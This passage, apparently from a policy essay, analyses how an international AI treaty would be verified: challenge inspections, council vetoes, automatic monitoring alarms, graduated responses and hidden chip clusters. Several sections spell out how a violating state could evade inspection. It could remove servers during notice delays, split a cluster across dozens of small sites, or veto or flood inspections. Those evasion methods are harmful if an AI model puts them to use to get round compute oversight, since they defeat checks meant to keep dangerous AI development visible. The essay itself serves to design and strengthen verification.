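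An inspection requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities". The draft doesn't define "credible", but its other articles define dangerous activities so broadly that an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would probably qualify. In that case, inspectors wouldn't have to show what the chips had been computing. Unlike the nuclear test ban, the draft allows information from human sources. It cancels confidentiality contracts that would silence informants, offers them and their families asylum, and treats retaliation against them as a violation. It also forbids states from deliberately hiding things from one another's satellites, so building underground to avoid notice could be a breach.

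Once the council calls for an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can keep inspectors out of an undeclared site for five days after learning its location. During the 24 hours, officials from other members may watch the site and inspect any person or vehicle that leaves, whereas chemical inspectors can't search people or private cars. The workers in the earlier example could unplug 1,200 of the 8,750 servers in that time, but would struggle to get them past the officials. These checks depend on officials arriving quickly. The draft would station inspectors at declared data centers, so some would already be in the country.

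The 24 hours begin only when the council decides, and the draft sets no deadline for that decision. A state that first asks for an explanation must also allow five days for the answer. The workers could remove 6,000 servers in those five days, before anyone had the right to check a truck. Negotiators could close most of this gap by letting officials watch the gates from the moment of the request.

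The quota of 20 visits a year, the same number as in the running example, may be too small for the plan Scher and colleagues describe. In an appendix on locating chips, they suggest sending inspectors to every aluminum smelter, and by the tenth day they want someone investigating every site with unusually high power use. In a country with 2,000 candidate sites, visiting them all at 20 a year would take a century. They may intend these early checks to fall outside the quota, since another article allows ordinary inspections while states gather their chips into declared sites, but they don't say so.

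The inspected state and the requesting state would both have to accept the inspectors, and the technical body would keep lists of approved people ready. This lets the host exclude known spies, but also lets it reduce the number of inspectors available. If two rivals each independently accept half of 100 qualified candidates, about 25 will be acceptable to both. If each accepts a fifth, only about four will be, fewer than half the number on a typical British trial team. The draft doesn't limit rejections. It also doesn't explain who approves the team for the requesting side when analysts raised the suspicion and no state made a request.

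Inspectors may pass on to the council only information relevant to the agreement. But the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered, including inspection results. A third country that admitted inspectors would have to assume that both governments would read whatever the inspectors reported.

### A vote for the suspected state

The Executive Council would at first have two members, the United States and China, and its decisions would require consensus. The draft doesn't bar a suspected state from voting, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues name the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model for challenge inspections, but under that convention blocking an inspection takes 31 of 41 votes, and the suspected state can't take part in the decision.

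In the running example, 20 visits to the most suspicious sites gave a 79% chance of catching a given violator. If a guilty government vetoes 90% of the requests that would expose it, that chance falls to about 8%, which is too low to deter even a state that would face a penalty four times its gain from cheating.

A veto would be weak evidence of a violation. Like the refusals of entry discussed earlier, it might only triple the odds, raising them from 1:22 to about 1:7 for a typical flag in the example. A violator that vetoed only one visit would draw attention to that site, so it would have reason to veto some harmless visits as well.

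If the suspected site is in a third country, that country's government has no vote, but either council member can veto the inspection. China or the United States could therefore shield an ally alone, whereas Russia would have needed 30 other votes to shield Syria from a chemical weapons inspection. The procedure would work best against countries that neither power wants to defend. Each member added to the council would have a veto too. If each member independently had a 90% chance of agreeing to a request, a council of two would approve 81% of requests and a council of ten only 35%.

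The same problem arises when a state refuses entry to inspectors. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. But a council member that refused entry could presumably block the finding against itself.

The proposed agreement restricts force less than it restricts inspection. A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement may sabotage or bomb the site without the council's approval, and the council reviews the attack afterward. Scher and colleagues treat this as a last resort. Their examples of steps that should normally come first include sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but not inspection. One government could therefore attack the building by the river on its own judgment, but would need the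 other's consent to look inside. It could end up attacking a compliant site that a visit would have cleared.

The rules on force also give a host country more reason to keep inspectors out. The draft presumes that any unauthorized training above its limits is meant to produce superintelligence, so a company's ordinary commercial model could expose the country to attack.

Scher and colleagues defend the council's structure because it reflects who holds power over AI, and they expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence services. A veto would make the agreement easier to sign, but a compromise could give each council member a few visits a year that the other couldn't veto. In the running example, six such visits to the sites with the strongest flags would catch a given violator about 67% of the time. That would deter a state whose gain from cheating was nearly twice its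 penalty, provided that real flags were as good as the invented ones.

### Alarms that need no accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want anomalies in monitoring data to automatically trigger inspections by a new international body, because states tend not to accuse a violator that has a powerful patron. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with reports that operators volunteer. States could still request inspections, and inspectors would routinely visit the largest facilities.

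They leave setting the triggers to later work, though this would determine how well the whole system performs. Whoever chose the alarm level would in effect decide how many needless visits to accept for each missed violation. Members would have to settle this before knowing which building would set off the alarm, which might make agreement easier, but they would still have a fair idea of who would be most affected. A government with many bitcoin mines, for example, would resist an alarm based on power use.

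One workable division is for technical staff to set the level and members to change it only by a large majority. Negotiators could also adapt a rule from the draft by Scher and colleagues, which lets the head of its technical body make urgent changes to the limits on training and on chip clusters. These changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them.

Continuous monitoring also requires a much lower error rate than a single search. If software checks 2,000 compliant sites every day and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks, it will produce 73 false alarms a year. Staying within 20 visits a year would require each site to set off a false alarm no more than once a century on average. Nobody has tested a detector well enough to guarantee that rate.

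False alarms would fall mostly on countries that share more data. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 compliant sites, and one supplies data on all of them while the other does so for only 200. If 2% of the monitored sites set off an alarm in a year, the first country receives 20 needless visits and the second four. A hidden data center with its own gas turbines might not appear in the grid data. The agreement could treat missing data as an anomaly, so that withholding information would also lead to a visit.

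Somebody would also have to pay for halting computing during inspections. An 84-hour halt at a site with 70,000 chips would cost about $12 million, as estimated earlier. When an automatic alarm triggers the inspection, there is no requesting state to charge. A fund paid for by all members could compensate the operators, but money couldn't compensate a state for lost secrets. Twenty such halts a year would cost $240 million, though many inspections would be at factories with little computing to interrupt.

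Governments can still use automatic alarms to harass each other. A hostile government could route chips through a rival's province to make the trade data look suspicious. A violator could also set off alarms at its own harmless sites to keep inspectors busy. Someone should therefore review the data before a team leaves, but that person would face the political pressure that automatic triggers are meant to avoid. A reasonable compromise is for an alarm to trigger an automatic request for explanation, followed by an inspection unless a large majority votes to stop it.

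The new body would also be hard to staff. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors would need some of these engineers to judge whether activity logs are genuine and to keep revising the procedures as the technology changes, though not to count chips.

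### Graduated responses to doubtful evidence

Most warning signs call for more options than sending inspectors or doing nothing. Baker and colleagues describe increasingly harsh responses, starting with a request for clarification. They note that earlier arms control work recommended a standing commission of experts to deal with ambiguities promptly.

If doubts remain, a focused investigation would concentrate on particular buildings, organizations or employees. Investigators could interview more people, check more chips, run new tests and assign more satellites to the area. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar when it counts all the nuclear material at a facility again. Because a recount is slow and expensive, operators also have a reason to keep their records in order.

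More intrusive checks would come next. A compliance test might normally report only yes or no, to protect the operator's secrets. Investigators could ask for a longer answer, though even a few kilobytes might reveal an algorithm. The host's employees could examine its declarations first, and foreign inspectors would read the code only if questions remained. In an emergency, the other side could demand that some or all of the state's AI clusters shut down during the investigation.

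Baker and colleagues don't say how much suspicion each step requires. The threshold formula can give an answer once someone estimates how much each step would harm a compliant site. The harms in the table are invented and are measured in needless visits. The table also assumes that a missed violation is as bad as 100 needless visits and that each step would prevent the miss.

| Response | Example at the building by the river | Harm if the site complies | Chance of a violation needed |
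|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Ask for the electricity contract | 0.05 | 0.05% |
| Focused investigation | Send inspectors and interview suppliers | 1 | 1% |
| More intrusive checks | Read activity logs and code | 10 | 9% |
| Temporary pause | Switch off the chips | 50 | 33% |

A flag that is right 4% of the time would justify the first two responses but not the others. If inspectors then found racks of undeclared AI chips, a violation would be likely enough to justify all four.

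The sequence suits known data centers better than hidden ones. As Baker and colleagues acknowledge, a shutdown reassures other states only about clusters they can monitor. Thermal images of an undeclared building might show whether the machines had cooled, but they would not show whether the chips had been moved elsewhere. Following the steps in order also gives a violator more time. It would be safer to first ban moving equipment out of the site, which would be a small burden on a compliant owner, and to ask for clarification while the ban is in force.

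Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, so that a state can't commit a large violation through many small ones that each leave some doubt. Suppose a small violation brings a gain of 0.5 and leaves ambiguous evidence half the time, while compliant behavior leaves it 5% of the time. A penalty of 1.2 for ambiguous evidence would come to 0.6 on average for a violator and 0.06 for a compliant state. The violator would lose more than it gained, but compliant states would sometimes be punished too.

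### Lawful sites in secret places

Harack and colleagues argue that openness conflicts with security more in some places than in others, depending on how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant detail a check exposes, and how much foreign intelligence agencies already know. If a rival has already mapped a building, letting inspectors in reveals less.

A particular difficulty is that armed forces dependent on AI chips won't want a rival to know where all the chips are, because the rival could target them. Harack and colleagues propose monitoring hardware that would check what the chips were doing while making them impossible to locate accurately. A defense ministry might accept this hardware more readily than an on-site inspection.

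But such an arrangement would weaken a search based on satellite images. If analysts found a large data center that appeared on no list, the host could claim it was one of the lawful hidden sites. To prove this, the host would have to confirm the location that the hardware was meant to protect. Each state could instead deposit a sealed list of its hidden sites when the agreement begins, then open a single entry if someone challenges that building. The host would lose little secrecy, because the rival would already have found the building. Harack and colleagues also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would make such cases less common.

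The proposed rules rely on counting chips to limit the possible size of a secret project, the same method that could cap the base rate. Secret chip production would weaken this method, though a country that spends heavily on known factories has less money and fewer engineers for hidden ones.

### Plan A and the size of a secret project

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a scenario called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize the plan, report that about 99% of AI computing takes place in large data centers that states could declare. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones.

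The remaining 1% is still a lot of computing. One percent of the 20.2 million leading chips counted earlier is about 200,000, enough to fill nearly three buildings like the one by the river. If they were H100s running at half speed, they would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in under three hours.

Plan A can tolerate this because the declared projects would have about 100 times as much computing power. Scher and colleagues disagree, arguing that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. This disagreement affects how much evidence inspectors should need before visiting a site. If the main fear is that a rival will pull ahead, missing a small site does limited harm, so a visit needs fairly strong evidence. But weak warning signs would justify visits if the fear is that anyone at all might build an uncontrollable system, because missing even a small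 site could then be disastrous.

The first view holds only while computing power decides who is ahead. In a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a defender of the plan says that algorithms spread to secret projects but chips don't, so the scenario lets computing power grow and holds back new algorithms. The defender adds that the estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a covert Chinese project doesn't yet account for the chance that the project would be detected. The post's author considers secret projects much more worrying if the agreement starts after AI has begun to speed up AI research.

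A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement describes a harder case, in which researchers discover an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence and both governments know of it. Each government could then use the method in secret, with more computing and knowledge than any outsider. A violator might need only a hidden 1% of computing, whatever the declared projects were doing.

Another recent proposal, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, would put human auditors in AI laboratories. It argues that they could easily spot forbidden training runs there, because AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments. The auditors wouldn't see a hidden site elsewhere, but they might notice that a group of engineers had stopped coming to work, or that the company had bought more chips than its logs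 could account for. Either would be a useful reason to look for such a site.

### Whether states would open their doors

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that a shared danger would be enough to produce a deal, because the US and China would still have to settle who keeps the lead in AI, who sets the limits and who inspects facilities linked to the military. In his view, Plan A appeals to China because it gives Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington would probably reject it for the same reason. If the agreement preserved a clear American lead, Beijing would see it as containment, and better inspection methods wouldn't resolve that dispute.

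*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a related criticism of Plan A, saying that the plan gives plenty of detail on making computing visible to governments but no procedures for making decisions. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty shows why this omission matters, because its decision procedure gives each of the two rivals a veto.

This skepticism is well founded for military sites. The United States twice proposed inspections anywhere, then retreated when it considered the risk to its own secrets. The skepticism is less convincing for commercial buildings, where inspectors could count chips without accessing the data. Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their proposed agreement in stages. Governments would begin with joint declarations, limited disclosures and research on verification, and would test ways of monitoring chips before accepting binding limits. This would show how much access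 each side actually allows, but it might take too long at the current pace of AI development.

### Whether small sites defeat the search

The other main doubt is technical, because satellites work well only for large sites and a violator could spread its chips over many small ones. It could rent 50 office suites and put 16 H100s in each, at a cost of about $25 million for the chips. If the chips ran at half their peak speed and lost nothing by being spread out, they would complete a forbidden run of 10^24 operations in about a month. No suite would stand out from the air. Scher and colleagues anticipated this and count chips networked to work together as a single cluster, which would make the arrangement illegal. But an inspector who entered one suite would find a lawful number of chips and would have to prove that they were working with the others. Even if inspectors had all 50 addresses,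 the quota would let them visit only 20 suites a year.

Better algorithms would make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a job that takes 10,000 H100-equivalents today would take about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four, far below the size that satellites find reliably. This is one reason they would ban research into more efficient training. That ban would also be hard to verify, because a few researchers with ordinary computers could break it.

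The doubters are therefore right about satellites, but Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers and chip sales records as very useful for detecting even clusters of 16 H100-equivalents. A supplier would have to provide 800 chips for the 50 suites and technicians would have to install them, and any of those people could report the project.
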